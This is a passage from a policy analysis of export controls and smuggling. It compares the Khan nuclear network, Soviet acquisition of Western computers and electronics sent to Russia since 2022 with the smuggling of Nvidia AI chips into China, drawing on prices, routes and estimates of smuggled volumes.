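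Libya then gave up equipment and records that exposed its suppliers. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. The government pardoned him but kept him under house arrest for about five years. Malaysia detained Tahir, and prosecutors in Germany, Switzerland and South Africa pursued other members. Their sentences were mostly light, so exposure probably did more than fear of prison to stop the network. Once customs services and intelligence agencies knew the members' names, the group could no longer pass as ordinary traders.

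In Libya's case, interdiction came close to meeting the strictest standard of success. Libya had received 20 complete P-1 centrifuges, parts for about 200 more and two sample P-2s, but the Khan network had not delivered the rotors for the 10,000 P-2s Libya wanted. Libya had little prospect of making those rotors itself.

The network collapsed too late to stop Iran and North Korea. Both had designs and sample centrifuges, and both were learning to build their own. They still needed special materials and instruments, but they could buy those through their own agents. In April 2003, before the BBC China was seized, officials intercepted 22 tonnes of German aluminium tubes suitable for centrifuge casings. The exporter had declared a Chinese buyer, but the tubes were for North Korea. In 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a plant that it said had 2,000 centrifuges.

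Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges by late 2013. One of its suppliers was Sihai Cheng, a Chinese trader who admitted in an American court that he helped send Iran more than 1,000 pressure gauges of a type used in enrichment plants. Cheng and his partners obtained the American-made gauges through China between 2009 and 2012, years after Khan's confession. A judge sentenced him to nine years in prison in 2016.

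### A state sponsor and a few specialists

The two campaigns differed partly because of money. Iran gives weapons to the Houthis for strategic reasons and can replace a lost cargo from its own factories. Khan's associates sold for profit, and although Libya was willing to pay them perhaps $100 million, they couldn't continue once governments were looking for them.

The number of people who could do the work mattered more. The Houthis' suppliers can replace one Yemeni fisherman with another as captain of a dhow, or a trader in Oman with one in Djibouti. Few people outside government programmes could organise the manufacture of an entire centrifuge plant, and by the end of 2004 the police knew of most of those who had done so for Libya. Khan's network also shipped its largest order in bulk, so one well-informed interception could expose years of work. The Houthis' supplies arrive in many boats,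 trucks and containers, and no single loss reveals the rest.

The effect of interdiction also depends on what the buyer can make itself, which changes over time. In 2015, stopping a missile shipment deprived the Houthis of missiles they could not build. Ten years later, they were assembling their own with parts from several countries. Iran had already learned to make its own centrifuges, so arresting Khan's associates did little to slow it. Libya was still waiting for its rotors and would have needed another seller had it wanted to continue, but no other network is known to have offered a complete enrichment plant.

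## Western computers smuggled to the Soviet bloc

Unlike Libya with its centrifuges, the Soviet Union could build its own computers, but they were years behind Western ones. From 1970 its intelligence services and trade officials ran a large campaign to obtain American computers and equipment for making chips. This campaign is the closest older parallel to AI chip smuggling, because the goods were advanced computers and the buyer was a rival state.

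### CoCom and the Soviet shopping lists

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to coordinate their export controls. By 1985 its members were Japan and 14 NATO countries, including the United States. They agreed on a common list of restricted goods, and each enforced it through its own licensing system. The aim was to deny, or at least delay, the Soviet bloc's access to advanced technology that would narrow the gap in military systems, according to *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel*, part of the National Academies' 1987 review *Balancing the National Interest*. The neutral countries Sweden, Austria and Switzerland stayed outside CoCom. Many non-member countries either did not recognise or did not enforce limits on re-exporting goods from CoCom members.

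President Nixon approved new American rules on computer sales in 1974. They were based on a study led by Gus Weiss, an official who describes it in a history for the CIA (Weiss, in *The Farewell Dossier*). The study found that the Soviet Union was short of computers and the foreign currency to buy them, so it would spend what it had on the most powerful machines, which were also the most useful for designing nuclear weapons and breaking codes. The new rules let companies sell somewhat faster computers than before but banned sales of the largest.

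The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes two Soviet programmes for getting around such rules. In one, weapons designers in 12 industries sent requests to the Military Industrial Commission (VPK). The VPK turned the requests into a list, often with a spending limit for each item, and assigned each request to the KGB, military intelligence or another agency. One request from the mid-1970s was for documents on IBM's 370 mainframe, which Soviet engineers used as the model for their Ryad computers. The VPK had about half a billion roubles a year for such purchases.

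The Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services ran the other programme, which bought controlled equipment in larger quantities for factories. They relied on Western middlemen, many of whom agreed their contracts in Moscow, out of reach of Western police. The middlemen set up front companies, bought and shipped the goods, and sometimes installed and serviced them. Soviet buyers paid well but not extravagantly, and middlemen could ask for more if a job became riskier. By the mid-1980s Western officials had identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that helped divert controlled goods.

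### Richard Müller and the VAX computers

Richard Müller, a West German businessman, had supplied the Soviet bloc since the early 1970s. At one point he had more than 75 firms in Western Europe and the United States. Between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chip-making equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars.

The US government put Müller on a list of forbidden customers in 1981. He still bought two VAX-11/780 computers over the next two years from the West German subsidiary of their American maker, Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), Time magazine reported. The buyer on paper was Deutsche Integrated Time, a company he controlled. The VAX was a powerful minicomputer that engineers could use to design chips.

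In late 1983 Müller tried to move seven VAXes at once. His front companies in South Africa and West Germany had bought them in the United States, and part of the shipment went from South Africa to northern Europe. On 9 November, officers in Hamburg detained computer equipment bound for the Soviet Union. US Treasury Secretary Regan (1983) thanked the West German finance minister for this in *Letter to Gerhard Stoltenberg from Donald T. Regan*. Later that month Swedish police and customs officers were watching four more crates in the port of Helsingborg, according to The Press' *Computer probe* (1983). The New York Times' *Sweden Bars Computers On Way to Soviet* (1983) reported in December that Sweden had kept the computers from going on to the Soviet Union.

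The seizures were a public success for customs. The Pentagon swapped the captured VAXes for an old IBM computer that the US Air Force didn't want, and used it to track export licences. Tech Monitor reports that a sign in the computer room dedicated it to the KGB, "which funded this project".

But Müller had been in business for about ten years by then. CIA director William Casey wrote in the agency's *Technology for Peace* (1984) that officials had seized several VAXes and 30 tons of related equipment. He added that "much larger quantities" of computing and electronic equipment had already reached the Soviet Union through Müller's firms, other smugglers and dishonest manufacturers. *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, another chapter of the National Academies' 1987 review, reports that some of the equipment from the 1983 operation got through too. Müller was still at large when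 the review appeared.

Other smugglers used different routes. In early 1984 an American customs official said that smugglers used the bridges between New York State and Canada extensively (The Christian Science Monitor's *US-Canada border called computer link for USSR*). In July 1986 investigators uncovered a shipment worth tens of millions of dollars that had gone through Belgium to a Turkish buyer in Austria. Two years later, customs agents in Miami arrested a man accused of trying to send a newer VAX to Bulgaria, and they said his network extended to eight foreign countries (Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988)). These networks seem to have replaced Müller's, but some may have operated alongside it for years.

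An American judge sentenced another West German, Werner Bruchhausen, to 15 years in prison for exporting more than $6 million worth of equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Techno-Bandit Gets 15 Years for Illegal Exports to Soviet Bloc*. But customs officers were unlikely to notice a well-disguised shipment once it had left the seller. There were too few of them for the huge volume of trade, and they were reluctant to open sealed cargo in customs-free zones without strong evidence. The National Academies thought tips from businesses might be the best defence, because a company could recognise a suspicious new customer in its own market. Government agencies had mostly failed to ask for such tips.

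### The Farewell documents and their figures

Much of what Western governments knew about the Soviet campaign came from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who evaluated stolen technology. French intelligence gave him the codename Farewell. He supplied about 4,000 KGB documents, and President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981.

The 1985 white paper drew on these documents. The Defense Department released it unsigned, but the CIA probably wrote it. Robert Gates, then the agency's deputy director for intelligence, sent out a copy with a note saying the reader might find the graphics and style familiar (Gates, in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*).

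The Office of the Secretary of Defense gives these figures for the VPK's programme between 1976 and 1980:

- Soviet agencies collected more than 30,000 pieces of equipment and over 400,000 technical documents.
- They fully met more than 3,500 of the VPK's requests. Intelligence services, including those of Eastern Europe, accounted for 60 to 70 percent of these.
- Soviet industries reported saving 1.4 billion roubles in research costs.

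The savings figure is the weakest of the three. It came from Soviet managers, who had reason to exaggerate the value of what they had received, but the white paper judged it conservative overall because it covered mainly salaries and other running costs and left out equipment and buildings. The savings don't clearly exceed the cost of getting the technology, because the VPK's fund would have come to about 2.5 billion roubles over five years. However, Soviet agencies may not have spent all of it, and saving time on a weapon may have mattered more to them than saving money. The National Academies concluded that nobody had produced a persuasive estimate of what Western technology was worth to Soviet research.

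Estimates of the programme's success rate also vary. The white paper says that Soviet agencies met about a third of requests each year, at least in part, and presents this as a sign that Western controls and counterintelligence were having some effect. According to the National Academies, half were fully met over the five years. Weiss puts the success rate of Line X, the KGB's technology branch, at two-thirds to three-quarters. These figures can all be right, because unmet requests stayed on the list for another year and Line X was only one of several collectors.

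Export controls could have stopped only some of these losses. The Soviet Union got many of its most valuable military secrets, such as radar designs for fighter aircraft, through espionage rather than diversion. The totals cover both, as well as unclassified papers that anyone could obtain. By Soviet estimates, about 70 percent of the items were under Western export controls. That share was about the same in the early 1980s as in the late 1970s, when the controls were looser, and the VPK expected to meet more requests than before.

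The Farewell documents did more damage to the campaign than any customs seizure. They identified more than 200 Line X officers, and Western governments expelled or exposed about 200 officers and their sources. Weiss writes that Line X's operations in Europe collapsed. The CIA also used the KGB's list of the technology it wanted to supply the agency with goods that would pass inspection and fail later, including altered computer chips that ended up in Soviet military equipment. If the KGB had found out, it would have had to distrust everything else it had smuggled. Weiss proposed this scheme, so he isn't a neutral judge of its success.

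### How far behind the Soviet Union was

U.S. agencies thought the Soviet Union was catching up in microelectronics. The CIA director put its lag at about five years in 1984, down from ten in the mid-1970s. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that the lag had shrunk from 10–12 years to 4–6, and attributed most of the gain to Western manufacturing equipment.

The National Academies, however, found that the Soviet Union was five to ten years behind in most technologies with both civilian and military uses, and didn't appear to be closing the gap. Roald Sagdeev, Mikhail Gorbachev's former science adviser, wrote in 1994 that Soviet computers and microelectronics had trailed Western standards by 15 years.

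The disagreement is partly about what to measure. A country can make a few modern chips long before its factories can produce reliable computers in quantity. The CIA and the Pentagon also wanted stricter enforcement, and a shrinking lead helped their case. The history of DEC's VAX-11/780 fits the more pessimistic estimates of Soviet-bloc progress. DEC announced the machine in October 1977. The East German company Robotron began copying it in 1985 and put the copy into production in 1988, about eleven years after the original.

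### Copying and repairing machines without the maker

Simple chips were fairly easy to copy. Soviet engineers modelled one microprocessor on Intel's 8080A and kept most of the part number. A more complex chip can have hundreds of thousands of connections, and an engineer who has traced them all still has to work out how the maker produced it. The National Academies noted that American companies needed considerable time to reproduce their own products in foreign subsidiaries, even with every manufacturing detail. They concluded that losing a few units of most products would have little military importance.

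Copying also tied Soviet computing to old designs. By the time engineers had obtained a machine, understood it and built a factory for the copy, Western companies were selling its successors. The National Academies suggest that reliance on outdated Western equipment may have preserved the Soviet lag, or even widened it.

Smuggled machines were also hard to maintain. Smugglers sent the Soviet Union a $70,000 American system for analysing aerial and satellite photographs by way of Britain. The Soviets then asked its maker, a California company called Comtal, to upgrade it. Federal agents seized the system when it arrived for the work, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet computer device siezed on return to US*. Some middlemen included repairs in the deal, but they had to find their own technicians.

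### Export controls or Soviet industry?

Soviet industry was bad at using new technology even when it could get it, so the Soviet lag doesn't show how much the controls achieved. The Soviet Union had bought about $50 billion worth of Western machinery since 1970, much of it legally, and still trailed. Factory managers often ignored orders to innovate because they feared missing their production quotas. Secrecy kept laboratories from learning about each other's work. *Zwischen Planwirtschaft und IBM. Die sowjetische Computerindustrie im Kalten Krieg* (Herrmann, 2012) describes rival Soviet computer makers that developed their own designs and hardly communicated.

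Lack of money would also have limited Soviet purchases if there had been no controls. Weiss's study had forecast only small sales of American computers for this reason.

The controls probably mattered most for supercomputers, the largest and fastest machines. American rules blocked their sale, Line X never got the designs, and Soviet engineers didn't manage to build one themselves. Weiss, who helped write the rules, partly credits them for this. The National Academies were more critical of the controls, but their view was compatible with his. They thought a complete embargo was possible only for very expensive goods that exist in small numbers, such as supercomputers. Personal computers and memory chips were on sale in so many places that they considered any control of them impractical.

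The controls kept the best machines scarce, but the overall lag probably lasted so long mostly because of Soviet industry's own failings. Military projects are further evidence. They had first claim on money, scientists and stolen technology, and many Soviet weapons in service were as modern as Western ones.

*Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* cites an estimate by a National Academies panel that the controls also cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year. The panel recommended keeping the controls but shortening the list of restricted goods and cooperating more closely with other countries, since most diversion took place outside the United States.

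### Small numbers of machines, large numbers of chips

The Soviet Union mainly sought single machines and the knowledge of how to make more. One VAX could help engineers design many chips, and one set of documents could guide a research programme. Manufacturing equipment had an even larger effect. Between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, the Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western equipment for making microelectronics. In a single year of the early 1970s, its illegal purchases included 30 machines for growing silicon crystals and 99 furnaces for processing them. Each could keep producing for years, so later seizures could not undo the loss.

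An AI developer, by contrast, needs a large number of identical chips. The 30 tons of equipment seized with Müller's VAXes weighed about as much as 200 B300 servers, too few for a cluster the size of the one that trained DeepSeek's V3.

Soviet buyers did smuggle some goods in bulk. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that trading companies might be shipping as many as 100 million Western integrated circuits a year to the Soviet bloc. These were small components, closer to what Russia buys for its weapons today than to AI servers. A thousand could fit in a suitcase, and losing one parcel would hardly have mattered.

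## Electronic components for Russia since 2022

Soviet trading companies bought small Western chips by the million, and Russian arms makers still depend on such parts. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union, the United States, Britain, Japan and their partners banned a wide range of exports to Russia, including electronics for missiles and drones. The EU's bans alone affected 2,182 product groups by the end of that year, according to *Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024). Russian buyers soon found other suppliers but paid higher prices.

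### The Common High Priority List

Customs officers can't watch 2,000 product groups equally closely, so the EU, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed on a Common High Priority (CHP) List of goods that matter most for Russian weapons. It has 50 codes from the Harmonized System, which customs services worldwide use to classify traded goods. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, describe its six tiers:

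- Tier 1 is integrated circuits, which precision-guided weapons need and Russia lacks the industry to make.
- Tier 2 is other electronics, such as parts for radio communication and satellite navigation.
- Tier 3.A is further electronic parts found in Russian weapons, and tier 3.B is mechanical and optical ones, such as bearings.
- Tier 4.A is equipment for making and testing electronics, and tier 4.B is computer-controlled machine tools.

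The codes are broad. One covers processors and controllers of every kind, so a chip for a cruise missile falls under the same code as one for a washing machine. Import figures for the list therefore include many civilian goods.

### Two ways to count Russian imports

Russia stopped publishing product-level trade figures in 2022. Researchers have since relied on two substitutes, which give different answers.

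The more detailed source is the Russian customs service's records, which researchers have obtained unofficially. Each record describes one transaction, including the product, value, weight, buyer and seller, and often the brand. A record might show that a Hong Kong trader sold an American company's chip, made in Malaysia, to a firm in St Petersburg and shipped it from Shenzhen. But the records omit much of the trade within Russia's customs union with Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and they have become less complete since 2023. Russian officials began concealing data on some electronic components in 2024, according to The Insider's *Suppliers of death*.

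The alternative is mirror statistics, which are other countries' reports of their exports to Russia. These are more recent, but they don't identify the brand or the companies involved. In the example above, they would show only a Chinese export. The UAE reports nothing, and some other countries report late. An earlier edition of the same series, *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), found that mirror statistics show considerably less trade than the Russian records, especially from China and Hong Kong.

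### The fall in imports and the recovery

Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, used the Russian records to track priority goods, which then fell under 45 codes. They did the analysis at the KSE Institute, a Ukrainian research centre, and wrote for the Yermak-McFaul group, a panel of experts that advises governments on sanctions against Russia.

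| Period | Average monthly imports | Change from before the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 – February 2022 | $1,040 million | |
| March – July 2022 | $565 million | −46% |
| August – December 2022 | $1,040 million | 0% |
| January – October 2023 | $932 million | −10% |

The recovery was probably stronger than it appears in the table, because Russian buyers had stocked up before the invasion. They imported $1.59 billion a month in the last quarter of 2021. Leaving out that quarter lowers the pre-invasion average to about $890 million, roughly the 2023 level.

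But Russia may have been getting fewer goods for about the same money. If prices had risen by 40 percent, $932 million in 2023 would have bought about a quarter less than $890 million did before the war.

Imports of other sanctioned goods recovered less. Bilousova and colleagues found a 29 percent drop in 2023 for a wider set of 485 products. *Trade sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) compared sanctioned with unsanctioned products and found that imports of banned products from the countries that banned them fell by more than half. Total imports of those products were still down 27 percent through 2023, even after Russia had found other routes and suppliers. Russian buyers seem to have worked hardest to replace the goods that the military needed most.

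The KSE Institute's latest figures suggest a much bigger drop. Using mirror statistics, Risinger and Hilgenstock reported in July 2026 that imports of priority goods had been more than 50 percent below their pre-war value for an extended period. Some of the difference from the 2024 study arises because mirror statistics miss sales that the Russian records included. The Russian records are the better guide to 2023, but for 2025 researchers have mainly the mirror statistics, which show no return to pre-war levels. Reasonably complete data end in October 2025, so the figures published in 2026 don't yet show what Russia imported that year.

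### New routes through China, Turkey and Central Asia

Shipments moved quickly to countries that had not joined the sanctions. bne IntelliNews' *Russian technology imports at pre-war levels, tougher export controls needed* gives the shares of priority goods by place of shipment:

| Shipped from | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Western countries | 50.9% | 5.7% |
| Mainland China | 27.2% | 56.3% |
| Hong Kong | 14.4% | 19.3% |
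| Turkey | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| UAE | 0.4% | 4.2% |

Companies based in the sanctioning countries still made at least 44 percent of the priority goods that Russia imported in the first ten months of 2023, according to Bilousova and colleagues. Their factories were often in China or Southeast Asia, so a chip could reach Russia without entering a country that had banned its sale.

*Decision to leave* uses the brand names in Russian customs records to distinguish rerouted Western goods from substitutes. It covers industrial goods and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). Traders in neutral countries made up for about a fifth of the lost direct trade by supplying the same Western brands. Russian buyers replaced another 23 percent of the lost dual-use trade and 39 percent of the lost industrial trade with brands from neutral countries.

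Rerouting began in the second month after the sanctions and levelled off in mid-2023. About 23 percent of Western-brand imports, by value, came through combinations of product, brand and exporting country that had never appeared in the records before.

Central Asia and the Caucasus received a lot of attention but carried a smaller share of the trade. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (*The Eurasian roundabout*, 2023) found that EU exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose as direct exports to Russia fell. Javorcik (2023) estimated that the new flows equaled only 5 to 10 percent of the drop in direct exports from the EU and Britain, although the share was very high for dozens of products.

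A later version of *The Eurasian Roundabout* describes a simpler method. An exporter declares that a truckload of goods is going to Kyrgyzstan and sends it across Russia, but it never arrives. European statistics then show an export, but Kyrgyzstan records no matching import. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov found that such losses were 30 to 50 percent more common among products under EU sanctions. After the EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in early 2023, the losses fell somewhat for those goods compared with others.

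### Pressure on foreign banks

In December 2023 President Biden signed an order that allowed secondary sanctions on banks. Secondary sanctions punish foreigners for doing business with a sanctioned country or company, even when no American takes part. Under the order, a foreign bank that handled payments for Russia's arms industry could lose access to the American financial system.

The sharpest response came in India. In 2023 Russia typically imported between $1 million and $10 million a month of Indian goods in tier 3.A. The figure reached $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August, when only China supplied more. In July the US deputy treasury secretary reportedly wrote to the Indian banks' association to warn its members about such business. By September the trade had fallen to $7 million, 95 percent below its peak. Risinger and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the threat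 of sanctions, but think efforts to balance trade between Russia and India also played a part.

A bank has far more to lose than a small trading company. Russian payments are a small part of a large Indian bank's business, but nearly all its international customers need dollars. A trading company set up to supply Russia may have no other business to protect.

The order affected other countries too. EconPol's *Russia Monitor* (2024) reported that payment problems had reduced Russia's total imports despite strong domestic demand. But Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate increase in the premium Russia paid for Chinese priority goods. The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2026) cites a Reuters report in which a source close to the Russian government said that China interrupts payments at times. The interruptions have evidently not been long or widespread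 enough to end China's role as the main supplier.

### How quickly a new company takes over

Western governments have also blacklisted individual trading companies. In late June 2022 the US Commerce Department listed Sinno Electronics, a Chinese supplier of chips to Russia, and the Treasury sanctioned it three months later. By December a company called MegaChips was shipping integrated circuits to Kvazar, a Russian electronics firm. Kharon's *Hong Kong network of firms suspected of evasion* shows that MegaChips had the same registered address and phone number as Sinno, and that their websites shared an internet address.

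The deliveries to Kvazar therefore appear about five months after the first listing and two months after the second, so listing one company did not close the network for long. These intervals don't measure how long it takes to set up a replacement, because MegaChips may have existed or traded before then.

Hong Kong's authorities don't help close such companies, because they enforce only UN sanctions, not those of individual governments. StateWatch's *Hong Kong and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) found that people from Russia or other former Soviet states had founded more than 20 percent of the Hong Kong suppliers of critical goods it examined.

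The number of companies involved also makes it hard for a blacklist to keep up. About 10,000 Russian companies imported more than $22 billion in sanctioned goods in 2024, according to The Insider. More than 2,000 of them had contracts with leading arms makers. Most of the intermediaries were small or medium-sized private firms, and Western governments had sanctioned only some of the largest resellers.

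Tom's Hardware's *$4 billion in restricted US chips flowed to Russia* reports that a New York Times investigation covered nearly 800,000 shipments between 2022 and 2024. More than 6,000 companies sent the goods, and several suppliers used the same room in a Hong Kong office building.

The sanctions made the trade less concentrated. Before the war, a single Russian distributor usually imported most of a given Western brand's products. *Decision to leave* finds that many new importers then entered the business and the leading importers' market shares fell. This is close to the free entry that the theory of illegal markets assumes.

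Some participants would be harder to replace. The Insider describes private manufacturers that import parts, assemble them into components and sell them to arms makers. These manufacturers have property, licences and hundreds of employees, so they can't close and reopen under another name, but they can hire an intermediary to import for them. KSE Institute (2025) found that logistics companies linked to the arms industry handled nearly half of cargo shipments from the Chinese border. Western governments can sanction these companies but can't send police to shut them down.

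The semiconductor researcher Chris Miller proposed in 2024 that governments add trading companies to their blacklists every month or two, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US, Allies Should Crack Down on Chinese Chip Suppliers to Russia*. If a network needs a few months to resume deliveries under a new name, monthly listings could interrupt its deliveries more often than occasional large ones. The Insider instead suggests sanctioning more than 300 suppliers at once, so that arms makers have no time to adapt.

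### What Russia pays

Estimates of the extra price that Russia pays range from about 25 to 300 percent, partly because researchers compare different things.

At the low end, *Decision to leave* finds that prices at the Russian border rose about 25 percentage points more for Western brands than for neutral brands of the same product. This gap measures the extra cost of insisting on the Western version and excludes any price increase common to both.

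*From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025), a study for BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, examines the prices of other countries' exports to Russia. The median price of sanctioned goods from China rose 87 percent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for sanctioned goods from other countries, according to *Despite their 'no limits' friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup* (Ma, 2025). China's exports of ball bearings to Russia rose 76 percent in value but fell 13 percent in quantity, so the price of a bearing doubled. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (Simola, 2026) reports that prices of sanctioned Chinese goods increased 40 to 60 percent more than those of other products. Prices of sanctioned goods from Central Asia doubled.

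The 300 percent estimate comes from Risinger and Hilgenstock, who compared what Russia paid China for priority goods in 2025 with what China's other customers paid. A 300 percent premium means Russia paid four times as much. But they found that across all its suppliers, Russia's premium over the world price was below 50 percent for most of the war.

Both figures can be right, because China sells many goods for less than the average world price. Suppose China sells a part to other customers for $10 and the average world price is $30. If Russia pays China $40, it pays 300 percent more than China's other customers but only 33 percent more than the world average.

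Sanctions didn't cause the whole premium. Russia already paid China more than other customers did in 2021, possibly because it bought better versions of the goods or smaller quantities. The premium doubled after Chinese sales grew in 2023. These averages also shift when buyers choose different products within the same code. It is therefore more plausible that sanctions added between 25 and 90 percent than 300 percent. That increase may also be shrinking, since Risinger and Hilgenstock saw the overall premium decline in the most recent months of their data.

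Much of the extra money probably goes to sellers who know that Russia has few alternatives. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) found that Russia's import prices jumped 15.7 percent between the first and second quarters of 2022, even though its new suppliers tended to come from cheaper countries. In the pricing formula for smuggled goods, seizures would explain little of this increase, because most of the trade passes openly through countries that don't forbid it. The premium reflects the cost of intermediaries, the risk of Western sanctions and the sellers' bargaining power.

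Price figures leave out some of the burden on Russian buyers. Simola cites Russian surveys in which companies often found that substitutes, particularly Chinese ones, were of lower quality. Miller reports that supply managers must constantly look for new sources. Trade statistics record only a part's arrival, not how long a factory waited for it.

Chinese goods have replaced some Western goods much more fully than others. By 2025 China supplied 95 percent of Russia's reported imports of static converters, which change electric power from one form to another. Some of these imports had previously come from Europe. But for two important groups of integrated circuits, Hong Kong took over the trade rather than mainland China, which suggests that Russia was still buying Western chips from resellers.

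Russian factories have had mixed success at making substitutes for imports. According to a BOFIT study described in bne IntelliNews' *Russian struggling with import substitution, study finds*, they had replaced imports of fairly complex radio equipment but not of simple cables.

### Did the controls fail, or work as a tax?

Russia's weapons output is the main evidence that the controls failed. Bilousova and colleagues cite Ukrainian government estimates that Russia could produce about 50 missiles a month in 2022, 100 in mid-2023 and 115 by the end of that year. Russia also learned to make Iranian-designed drones itself.

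Russia kept building weapons with Western parts. Ukrainian investigators had identified almost 2,800 foreign components in captured or destroyed Russian weapons by early 2024. American companies were responsible for 72 percent of them and Chinese companies for only 4 percent. Some of the components may have come from stocks Russia built up before the war. But specialists who took the weapons apart saw no clear sign that Russia was switching to Chinese or Russian substitutes, even though output was rising.

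The controls may have had an effect even though output grew, because the government was also spending heavily. Simola estimates that government support for the economy, much of it for war-related industries, was about 12 to 13 percent of GDP between 2022 and 2025. Without sanctions, the same money might have bought more missiles.

Egorov and colleagues come closer to measuring that effect by comparing Russian firms that had relied on imports that were later sanctioned with firms that had not. Output at the dependent firms fell by 14 percent through 2023, and competitors did not make up the loss. Firms in the military supply chain suffered similar declines. This is strong evidence that the sanctions did damage, but missile production could still grow because the government could direct scarce parts and money to the weapons it wanted most.

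If Russia spends $932 million a month on priority goods and sanctions have raised prices by 25 to 87 percent, this tax costs it roughly $2 billion to $5 billion a year. *Russia's struggle to modernize its military industry* (Boulegue, 2025) puts projected defence spending for 2025 at 6.3 percent of GDP, or about $113 billion if GDP is the same as in 2021. The extra cost would equal about 2 to 5 percent of the defence budget, though civilian buyers pay part of it.

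For a single weapon, the increase could be even smaller. If a missile costs $1 million and contains $20,000 worth of foreign electronics, doubling the price of the electronics raises the missile's cost by 2 percent, which a government at war will pay.

The EU's sanctions envoy, David O'Sullivan, has nevertheless argued that sanctions are crippling Russia's economic and military power, according to ICIJ's *Hong Kong firms feed European tech to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2026). The production figures don't support so strong a claim. They fit better with Simola's finding that sanctions have imposed real costs, but not enough to halt the war.

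The controls may do more damage in the long run. Boulegue argues that sanctions and the war are slowing the modernisation of Russian weapons. But Facon (2026), in *The Russian arms industry and sanctions*, notes that the industry already struggled before 2022 to design equipment that wasn't based on Soviet models, so the recent sanctions can't be the only cause of the slowdown.

### Why microchips are harder to stop than AI servers

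Russia can buy its chips in very small lots. The Hong Kong supplier Woeroon appears in records of more than 25,000 shipments to Russia between 2022 and 2024, worth $27.9 million in total, according to StateWatch's *At least 200m worth of microchips, military and dual-use equipment*. The average shipment was worth about $1,100, and one B300 server costs the same as about 450 shipments of that value.

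The military also needs few chips compared with an AI developer. If each of the 115 missiles that Russia could make in a month needed 100 foreign chips, and a suitcase held 500, 23 suitcases a month would be enough. Smugglers of AI servers have to move tonnes of equipment for a single large cluster.

Sellers have little chance of recognising a military order. Chip makers sell through layers of distributors, and the same chip may go into a car or a missile. China legally imports so many of these goods that analysts can't use trade totals to detect the small part that goes on to Russia. A buyer of hundreds of AI servers, by contrast, needs a data centre, which the seller can ask to see.

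Large, expensive goods aren't always easier to control. Machine tools are the only tier of the priority list whose imports have grown since the sanctions began, although the sanctioning countries include the world's leading makers. Russian factories turned to Chinese machines, paying a premium of almost 300 percent in 2025. They did not need to smuggle a Western machine if a Chinese one was good enough. Controls on AI servers will likewise lose much of their effect if Chinese companies can make comparable chips in large numbers.

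## Nvidia chips smuggled to China: quantities, routes and networks

Smugglers have sent far more AI chips to China than researchers expected, even though AI servers are shipped by the tonne, while the chips a Russian missile factory needs can fit in a few suitcases. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) estimated that hundreds of controlled chips would reach China in 2023. By the end of 2025, the total smuggled was probably several hundred thousand.

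### Forecasts and later estimates

Grunewald and Aird also estimated that about 5,500 smuggled chips would reach China in 2025 if Chinese buyers tried to smuggle on a large scale and governments took no new action. Their 95 percent interval ran from 150 to 200,000. They thought smugglers might bring in 1,500 chips by setting up many shell companies that each placed small orders with distributors. Smugglers might bring in 14,000 if they instead ran a few real cloud-computing companies as fronts, bought in bulk from Nvidia or a server maker, and sent much of the hardware on to China.

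*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI computing, gives the most detailed estimate of actual smuggling. The table shows its medians, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

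The median for 2025 is about fifty times what Grunewald and Aird expected, and is above the top of their interval. Smuggled computing power tripled between the two years while the number of chips rose by two-thirds, because smugglers had switched to Blackwell chips. Epoch AI counts one B200 as about 2.5 H100s.

Smugglers brought an estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median estimate is about a third of China's computing power, and at the top of the range smuggled chips would make up most of it. These figures exclude machines that Chinese companies rent abroad.

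The same 660,000 is only about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power. That percentage is a rough measure of the leakage share, the fraction of all chips sold that is diverted. Smuggling can therefore matter a great deal to China while making up a small part of Nvidia's business, and sellers have to identify a few false customers among many real ones.

### Two ways to count smuggled chips

Every smuggled chip is diverted from the lawful supply chain and then sold in China. Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips at each of these two points and combined the estimates.

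The diversion estimate starts from allegations in indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Other smuggling has never come to light. To account for this undetected smuggling, the researchers assumed a detection rate, the share of smuggling that authorities or reporters ever learn about, even after delivery. Their median is 25 percent. Nobody has measured this rate for AI chips, so they drew on the rates for tax evasion, about 25 percent, and corporate fraud, about 33 percent.

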